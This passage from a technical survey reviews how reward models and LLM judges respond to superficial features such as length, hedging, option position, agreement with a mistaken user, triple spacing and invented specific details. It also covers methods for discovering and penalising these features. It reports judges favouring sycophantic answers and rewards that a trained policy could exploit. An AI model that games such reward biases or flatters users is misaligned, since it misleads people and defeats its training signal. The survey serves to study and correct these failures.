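| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 42 points in the 2024 model to 4 in the best V2 model. But normal accuracy also rose by 22 points, so the newer models are better at recognising correct answers, and a larger c raises hard accuracy even if s stays the same. The smallest V2 model still has a gap of 36 points despite its curated training data, so the data alone don't remove the gap.

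Results in 2026 depend heavily on the training data. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on the older Skywork data scored 88% on easy comparisons and 42% on hard ones. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, close to the 92.8% of the V2 model based on Llama-3.1-8B. An average over the three difficulty levels doesn't show how much of the remaining error is due to style.

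A model can also score well on hard comparisons because it has the opposite bias, towards plain, short answers. The language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons, far above the 2024 leader, but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it has this bias. Test sets made up entirely of hard cases can't reveal it. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes one such set, taken from human votes in Chatbot Arena, in which people preferred the shorter of two answers and the longer was at least 1.3 times its length, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

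Small differences in RM-Bench scores mean little, because papers report different scores for the same model. For the OffsetBias reward model on hard comparisons, Liu and colleagues report 50.2%, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 56.9%. The test also doesn't hold length quite fixed in the normal comparisons. In the chat section, detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens (words or parts of words) when correct and 406 when wrong.

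### Five reward models tested feature by feature

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models. One dates from 2023 and is based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The four newer models include three from the Skywork V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 8B. For length, hedging, position and agreement, the researchers changed the text and measured how the scores changed, so these results are causal. For resemblance to particular models' writing, they measured only a correlation.

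#### Length

The length test uses school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem has three answers: a concise correct one, an incorrect one and a verbose correct one. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the first two, which average 171 and 184 words, then expanded the concise correct answer to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored each of the two correct answers above the incorrect one.

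| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model rewards verbosity. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. The four newer models penalise verbosity, so they more often preferred an incorrect answer to a correct but verbose one.

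Llama 3.1 8B rewrote only the verbose answer, and a model that small may have added mistakes or clumsy explanations along with the extra words, so some of the penalty could be deserved. But the rewriting can't explain why the older model's scores moved in the opposite direction on the same texts.

#### Hedging

The tests of hedging, position and agreement use four sets of questions with known answers: PlausibleQA, BigBench, MMLU and a multiple-choice version of the maths problems. To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

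Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths problems, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also preferred the direct version of a wrong answer to the hedged version more than 99% of the time.

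Most of these models penalised hedging almost as much on questions they got wrong as on questions they got right, where a preference for directness makes sense. The Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer for 99.8% of the MMLU questions it could answer and 98.7% of those it couldn't. The Allen AI model's preferences were more sensible on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%.

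In a related test, the team attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked whether the reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. The correlation was between 0.00 and 0.35, so the confidence a model rewarded was at best weakly related to whether it could answer correctly.

These results concern one hedging phrase in one-sentence answers, where the phrase makes up most of the text. A hedge in a long answer would probably have less influence.

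#### Position

Position here means the place of the correct option in a list within the prompt, because reward models score one answer at a time and so can't be affected by the order of two answers. The researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D and changed nothing else. This is the cleanest of the five tests because it needs no rewriting.

Accuracy should not depend on the position, but Fein and colleagues report deviations of 2 to 28% across the options. In their detailed results, the standard deviation of accuracy over the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa on the maths problems and between 0.8 and 17.2 points for the newer models, depending on the model and the questions.

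They also listed the options in an ordinary sentence and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. DeBERTa had the largest gap, 37 points, and favoured the last option. The newer models generally favoured the first, and the Llama-based Skywork model had a gap of 24 points on the maths problems but less than 4 on the other three sets.

#### Agreement with the user

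To test the effect of agreeing with the user, the team added a sentence to the prompt giving the user's suggested answer. They kept only questions where the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without any suggestion, and they measured the effect separately for correct and incorrect suggestions.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
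| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. All five models favored a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, although they had identified the correct answer before the user spoke.

The second column suggests that not all of this is deference. DeBERTa stopped preferring the correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user endorsed that answer, so the added sentence seems to have disrupted its scores in general. The Allen AI model almost never did so, which makes its 58% much better evidence of a preference for agreement. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length to the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

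The rate also depends on the subject. The Llama-based Skywork model scored answers that agreed with a wrong user above correct ones on 51% of the maths problems but only 12% of the PlausibleQA questions. If a model's reward for correctness is smaller in maths, the same reward for agreement will reverse more rankings there.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives weaker, correlational evidence of the same tendency. Its reward model is a weighted sum of scores on a list of qualities, fitted to preferences from the language model Gemma. Gemma was told to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. That weight could reflect qualities missing from the list, so it doesn't prove that Gemma rewarded sycophancy itself.

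#### Resemblance to a model's writing

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. They used 4,800 answers and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each answer, they calculated how probable the text was under each language model, per byte, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means that the answer is more typical of that model than of the others.

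The correlation between this value and the reward was weak on average, with a mean absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models. Some individual correlations reached absolute values of 0.2 to 0.4. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Based on the squared correlations, resemblance was associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16% in the stronger cases.

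These figures don't show that style affects the reward. The answers respond to different prompts, and the team did not rewrite any answer in another model's style, so differences in subject could produce the correlations instead. The results also don't suggest that reward models favour the language model they were built from, because resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the strongest positive correlation for all five reward models, including the two based on Llama and the one based on DeBERTa.

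### Language models as judges

Developers also use general language models to judge answers. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven such judges with seven reward models. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For features of the text, such as length or tone, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove the feature from the preferred answer and add it to the other. They kept only the new pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still rated the answer people had preferred as better.

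The table gives the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column covers all twelve tests for the language models but only nine for the reward models, because some tests, such as changing the order of two answers, don't apply to reward models.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Agreement | Assertive tone | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
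| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 20.7 | 23.3 |

The best reward models were about as robust as the best language models. Judges fine-tuned specifically for evaluation were less robust, changing 24 to 42% of their correct verdicts. Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. The Allen AI model and the Llama-based Skywork model were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the Allen AI model changed twice as many correct verdicts.

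The three newer reward models of this size rank in the same order on agreement as in Fein and colleagues' test, though with lower rates. Tone also mattered much less than the hedging phrase. The answers here are ordinary chatbot replies, which contain more evidence of quality than one-sentence answers.

Some of the overturned verdicts reflect general inconsistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is much stronger evidence of bias. The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro may make the percentages too low, because it removes pairs that would mislead a judge similar to Gemini.

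The tests for gender and race have a different weakness. Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the preferred answer and left the other unchanged. This reversed 15 to 55% of the reward models' correct rankings. Any irrelevant opening sentence may lower an answer's score, so the comparison needs a neutral sentence as a control.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges on their double rewrites. These language models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models in the same study were close to the human rate. The prompts stated opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so the test measures flattery and validation more than factual deference.

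All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes further tests that use questions with known answers. The tests add invented citations or professional formatting to wrong answers and randomize the order of the answers, so that a preference for the first position can't be mistaken for a preference for citations.

### Why findings on length disagree

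Studies differ on whether reward models favour long answers, barely respond to length or penalise it, partly because the studies tested different models. The four reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, all trained on the older Skywork data, chose the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time.

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for verbosity from their training data. Fein and colleagues think this effort went too far and caused the reversal in the newer models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar case, in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Fein and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size, base model and amount of data. Training one base model on both the original and the corrected data would test the explanation directly.

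The studies also measure different quantities. Fein and colleagues' results give three answers for the same five reward models.

| Measurement | DeBERTa | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, all answers in RewardBench 2 | 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| Correlation among 64 answers to the same maths problem | 0.30 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Change in accuracy when the correct maths answer becomes verbose | +34 points | −8 to −25 points |

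The correlation in the first row includes the effects of differences between prompts and any real merits of the longer answers, so it does not by itself show that the newer models favour length. Even within a single set of answers to AlpacaEval prompts, comparing only answers to the same prompt reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.10. Comparing rewrites, as RATE does, likewise removed much of FsfairX's apparent length bias.

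Different interventions can also give conflicting results for the same model. The Allen AI model penalised verbose maths answers more than any other model, yet 38% of its correct verdicts changed in Zhou and colleagues' length test, which lengthened the worse answer and shortened the better one. The Skywork models also penalised verbose maths answers but did better on RM-Bench when the correct answer had the more elaborate style.

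The two studies test different ranges of length. RM-Bench compares a summary with a full answer (about 40 tokens against 350 in the chat section), and the summary may lack useful detail. Fein and colleagues compare an ordinary solution with one nearly three times as long. The newer models' rewards may therefore rise until an answer is reasonably complete and fall once it becomes padded. Differences in subject and formatting could also explain the results. Scoring each answer at five or six lengths, with the same facts and formatting throughout, would show whether the reward peaks at an intermediate length.

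## Finding superficial features nobody listed in advance

Every test in the previous section starts with a feature someone already suspected. Fein and colleagues could measure the effects of length and of agreement with the user because they chose those features beforehand. If a reward model also added half a point for three spaces between words, none of their tests would have revealed it.

Researchers have looked for unsuspected features both in preference data and in reward models themselves, and the two searches answer different questions. A feature W predicts the labels in a dataset if

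P(chosen | W = 1) ≠ P(chosen | W = 0).

A reward model uses a feature if the feature has a causal effect on its scores. A feature that predicts the preference labels may have no such effect, because training may fail to pick it up. A feature may also affect the scores without predicting the labels, because the effect may come from the language model the reward model was built on and not from any preference pair.

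### Searching a dataset

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates the search for superficial features in text classification. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples in batches of 40 and proposes patterns that recur but don't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so a program can apply it to every example with consistent results. One rule is true if the second sentence of a pair has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the system merges near-duplicates. For the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, 5,000 examples yielded 625 candidate rules, of which 172 remained after these steps.

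Next, the system splits the data 70/30 and tests every rule against every label on the larger part. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the 5% level by chance even if no rule were linked to any label. The system therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, to set a stricter threshold. Rules that meet it must pass again on the remaining 30% of the data, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The system then ranks the remaining rules by strength, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.

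Finally, GPT-4o edits examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. The rule's code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

This test confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect came from sentence pairs that share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the predicted probability of implication by 15 points. All ten patterns had passed an earlier correlational check on both classifiers, so the difference between BERT and RoBERTa appeared only when the sentences were edited.

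The pattern that failed on both classifiers had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. It is present when the first sentence contains a word such as "always" and the second a word such as "never". Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither classifier uses it, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the confirmed patterns. They calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

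A feature with a confirmed effect also isn't necessarily spurious. When the team applied the method to toxic comments, the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot". Insults do make a comment toxic, so the classifier was relying too heavily on a genuine feature. In film reviews, by contrast, words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but edits that removed them and kept the sentiment changed the classifier's probability by less than 1 point on average. The classifier was evidently responding to the sentiment, regardless of wording.

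The edits are imperfect. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 kept the correct label. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

#### Patterns in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the first two stages, but not the editing test, on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test of reward models. The table lists some of the patterns that passed.

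| Part of the dataset | Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal of a request involving personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

In a sixth part, which tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

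Ravuru and Srivastava write that the search recovers known reward-model biases, but they didn't score any answers with a reward model, and a reward model's scores might not depend on any of the patterns in the table. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, so the patterns may not occur in the data used to train reward models. Some of the patterns may not be errors, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. The results for length run counter to the familiar bias, because long answers in the Focus and Ties sections are mostly the rejected ones, and a reward model that favoured length would do worse there.

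These patterns show how a reward model could get a good test score for the wrong reason, as with the boxed maths answers in the original RewardBench. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to delete the phrase "step by step" from the chosen answers and score them again.

The statistical stage can also confirm features that matter only for one topic. Mentioning a Harry Potter house predicted that an answer would be chosen, with an odds ratio of 3.60, and Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise specific to that topic. Their split balances the labels but not the prompts, so answers to one question about Hogwarts could appear in both parts. The pattern would then replicate even if it isn't general.

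### Explaining pairs of scored answers

*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) trains a small language model, the explainer, to list features that might explain why a reward model scored one answer to a prompt higher than another. One such feature is "Restates the original equation before solving it". The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then sampled new explanations for 4,000 pairs of answers and tested each one. Another language model added the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. An explanation passed if both rewards moved as predicted. Further training with DPO made the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass.

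The team tested the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature gives some protection against a rewriter that polishes whatever it touches, because polish would raise the reward in both cases and the removal test would tend to fail. It doesn't protect against a change that always accompanies the feature. In one published example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer contradicts itself about whether they have wings. The proposed feature is answering the question directly before giving context. To add it, the rewriter inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the answer more direct, but it also added a clear, correct statement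 that the original lacked.

The test is also lenient because it counts any movement in the right direction, however small. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower a reward, and the two directions are independent, a quarter of irrelevant features will pass.

To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 grouped these into six candidate biases:

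- padding that adds words but little content
- polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding uses or topics the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect"
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

Keeping only the pairs where the reward model disagrees with people is sensible, because it excludes many features that deserve to be rewarded, but it leaves very little data. If the reward model agreed with people on 80% of the pairs, all six candidate features came from about ten pairs. Measuring each feature's average effect on reward across several hundred new answers would be a much stronger check.

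The search was also partly guided by existing ideas about what to look for. The prompt for generating explanations mentions unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and three of the six candidates closely match these examples. About a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets built around known forms of reward hacking. The method can turn a vague suspicion into a specific, editable feature, but these results are weaker evidence that it can find a feature nobody had thought of.

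### Refining guesses over several rounds

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, took more care to avoid such hints. They searched for biases in the Llama-based Skywork V2 model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They gave a language model several answers to one prompt, along with their rewards, and had it suggest features that set the high-scoring answers apart. The instructions didn't mention reward models, so that the language model wouldn't simply list biases it had read about. The researchers also reversed the scores, presenting the best-rewarded answers as the worst, to draw the language model's attention to faults in those answers.

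For each proposed feature A, other language models rewrite answers to include it. The search uses two measurements:

- R(A), the average change in reward when an answer gains the feature
- J(A), the share of comparisons in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, prefers the version with the feature.

A feature counts as a bias if the reward model favors it (R(A) > 0) but the judge does not (J(A) < 0.5). The search starts with 64 candidate features, keeps the most promising and uses a language model to generate four variations on each. After five rounds, ten remain.

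This process revealed that, on questions about politicians, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The table shows the steps in the search that led to this finding.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
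| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features weren't biases, since the reward model penalised them just as the judge did. The search took this direction only because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the last change of 0.41 implies that people would choose the triple-spaced version about 60% of the time. The preference appeared for most, but not all, of the conversational topics the team checked.

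In a second case, users asked about plausible events that never happened, and the search results suggested that the reward model favored short, unsourced quotations from named officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and wrote their own description, covering any specific but false detail about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which on the same scale implies a preference of about 93%. The judge preferred the version with these details only 16% of the time. A feature that the search identifies may be a special case of a broader one, so a person still has to read the examples.

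#### How many of the findings held up

Searching through hundreds of candidates will turn up some that look good by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the survivors on held-out prompts, using rewriters from three companies, and removed duplicates and harmless features by hand. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics they had searched. They tested these once more on unseen prompts and required at least two rewriters to agree. If p₂ is the middle of the three rewriters' p-values, the criterion is

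17 × 2 × p₂ < 0.01,

so p₂ had to be below about 0.0003. Ten of the 17 candidates met this standard for both the reward model and the judge.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ten, but systematic errors are still possible. To save money, the researchers compared each original answer with a single rewrite, so any polish the rewriter adds is counted as part of the feature's effect. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone. They also used three rewriters, which rules out the quirks of one model but not habits that all three share. For triple spacing, a program could easily avoid the problem by inserting the spaces without changing a word.

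Some of the other candidates have a different problem, which is that the rewrite makes many answers several times longer. Many original answers were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." One rewrite adds a suggestion to see a mental health professional, and another adds a list of mistakes that get people caught. The reward model may simply give higher scores to refusals with any added content, and adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

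Another weak point is that Wang and colleagues use Claude as the judge instead of people. They print examples so that readers can see the rewrites are worse. The examples are convincing for triple spaces but less so for the mental health suggestion, which some readers would welcome in a reply to a frightened conspiracy theorist. The method finds disagreements between two models, and someone still has to decide which of them is right.

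#### What the search may have missed

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step overlooks biases by deliberately adding some to the rewards. They adjusted the rewards of answers that opened with a word like "Sure" or contained headings or lists, then added random noise. The language model still proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the added bias. It did best when a fair number of the answers had the feature and a fair number didn't.

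The first result is weak evidence that the model can find unfamiliar features, such as extra spaces. If it proposes headings even when the rewards carry almost no information about them, it may be guessing familiar features instead of inferring them from the scores. Repeated rounds of refinement can find features that no sampled answer contains. In a comparison with 320 candidates per method, five rounds found more than a single large batch of guesses, but the team ran each version only once.

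### Looking for features in internal representations

A language model that proposes features can only suggest those it can put into words. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit until the naming step, because they find components before anyone names them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used them in *What's In My Human Feedback?* to produce readable descriptions of what is preferred in preference data. Like UNMASK's statistical stage, their method describes the labels, not a reward model.

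Autoencoders can also be applied to the reward model itself, but the results so far are modest. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) thought their version was unlikely to find spurious features in a large dataset on its own, because it had missed some of the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried the approach and found it less fruitful than asking a language model.

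### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A search of preference data cannot find a bias that the reward model had before it was trained on that data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such biases by having the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method needs no rewriter and no guess about which answers matter.

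Of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. To check for a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. They compared the ranks of words from a list that psychologists use to study two kinds of value, agency (success, skill) and communion (love, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did.

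Half the questions asked for the worst thing ever, which served as a control. The pattern of Gemma-based models giving communion words high scores reversed on these questions, so word frequency alone doesn't explain it. If it did, the words would have scored high on both kinds of question. The findings for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity are weaker. Differences in their scores went the same way for the best and the worst thing, so some models may give these words higher scores regardless of what the question asks.

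#### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to these words before any reward training. They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. Like DPO's implicit reward, it depends on the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, log(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Taken alone, this ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore used

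½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9 but the weighted score is 0.000003. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the log ratio is 1.1 and the weighted score is 0.44. Across the shared vocabulary, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

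The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model, so comparing them can't show what causes the difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again, and they describe it as surprisingly durable as the amount of preference data grows. The identical labels can't explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the base models' training caused it.

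Scoring every possible answer is impractical for longer answers, because the 85,517 shared tokens in one of the comparisons make about 7.3 billion two-token answers. A preference among single words may also have little effect on the score of a full paragraph, which contains much more to score. The search covers every token, but the concepts of agency and communion came from an existing word list, so a bias that matches no list would be harder to recognise.

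The question of the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so neither preference is an error the way rewarding triple spaces is. But if two reward models trained on the same labels disagree, at least part of their scores doesn't come from the people whose preferences they are supposed to represent.

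## Making a reward model ignore a feature

Developers who find that a reward model responds to a superficial feature can change its training loss, its training data or the finished model. The usual aim is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues defined in 2021 for text classifiers. Let Y(z) be the version of an answer in which a feature Z, such as length, has the value z. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

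R(x, Y(z)) = R(x, Y(z′))

for every prompt, every answer and every pair of values z and z′. This is stricter than an average effect of zero, in which opposite effects can cancel.

Researchers call nearly all the methods below causal, but they mean different things by it. Some change a text or a model's internal activity and measure the result. Others assume a causal graph and derive a training rule from it, and still others use causal ideas only as motivation.

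### A training penalty for dependence

Checking counterfactual invariance directly requires both versions of each answer. Veitch and colleagues showed that invariance also has consequences for unedited data. An invariant score can depend only on the part of a text that Z doesn't influence. If that part is statistically independent of Z, the score is too. A developer can train for this independence without editing any text.

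The kind of independence to train for depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Suppose a critic rates a film and then writes a review to match, so the label causes the text. If critics give horror films lower ratings, even a classifier that ignores genre will score horror reviews lower on average. In this case, training should therefore require conditional independence, meaning that the classifier's scores are unrelated to genre among reviews with the same rating.

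With preference data, a person reads the answers before choosing, so the text causes the label. Suppose half of all answers are correct and half are confident, with no relation between the two, and a labeller approves any answer that is correct, confident or both. Then all the approved hesitant answers are correct, but only half of the approved confident ones are. A reward model that responds only to correctness will therefore score approved hesitant answers higher on average. If we required its scores to be independent of tone given the label, we would wrongly count this difference as a bias. Its scores are unrelated to tone over all the answers, so the right requirement here is plain independence.

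This rule for preference data assumes that nothing else links Z to the rest of the text. The assumption fails if, for example, a writer's knowledge makes answers both longer and more accurate, or a developer filters the data by both label and length.

#### Measuring the distance between two sets of rewards

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turn the independence requirement into a penalty. If rewards are independent of length, long and short answers have the same distribution of rewards. The team measures any difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. MMD searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between them. With a kernel k, which measures how similar two numbers are, its square can be calculated as

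MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from one distribution and b and b′ from the other. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2).

MMD can detect differences between reward distributions that have the same average. Suppose half the long answers get a reward of 0 and half get 2, while every short answer gets 1. Both groups average 1, but the squared MMD is 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35. MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

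For a feature with many values, such as length, Wang and colleagues sort the answers into bins and add up the distances between every pair of bins. The training loss is

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. Their causal graph implies only the plain version, and they give a practical reason for the conditional one, namely that developers mostly care about a model's ability to produce the chosen kind of answer.

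#### Where each version works

The conditional penalty worked better than the plain one in a test on flattery. As in Ng and colleagues' test, the user suggested an answer, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly with correct answers. In this test, it appeared in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The plain penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

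The conditional penalty worked better, even though the team's graph does not imply it, because of how they built the data. They inserted the phrase according to the label, so the label influenced the text, as in the film reviews. Consider an ideal reward model that gives correct answers 2 points and wrong ones 0. Four in five answers with the phrase are correct, compared with one in five without it, so the average score is 1.6 with the phrase and 0.4 without it. Under the plain penalty, this ideal model counts as biased. The conditional penalty is zero, because all chosen answers score 2 and all rejected ones score 0, with or without the phrase.

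The test also provides little evidence about deference to mistaken users. The user in the prompt template always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The penalty suppressed a stock phrase, which is easier than distinguishing warranted from unwarranted agreement.

The conditional penalty failed on film reviews. Wang and colleagues turned sentiment classification into a preference task, with the right label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. They filtered the training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as music. The table gives results for the fine-tuned policies on reviews that mention the concept. A positive bias score means the policy leans towards "positive" when the concept is present.

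| Reviews and concept | Measure | No penalty | Plain penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, price | Bias | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Yelp, price | Accuracy | 71.5% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| IMDB, music | Bias | 13.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, music | Accuracy | 74.0% | 88.4% | 55.7% |

On Yelp, both penalties reduced bias and improved accuracy. On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most but brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell for the two other IMDB concepts, acting and comedy. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a penalty of zero, so a strong penalty can remove a bias by making the model unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy alongside bias.

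The plain penalty misses a different kind of bias in this experiment, because the concept appears in the review, which both answers share. Suppose a reward model gives "positive" 1 point and "negative" 0 when a review mentions music, and does the reverse otherwise. Half its rewards are ones and half are zeros whether or not the review mentions music, so the plain penalty is zero despite the bias. This may be why the conditional penalty left less bias for eight of the nine concepts in the study.

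#### Satisfying the penalty without becoming invariant

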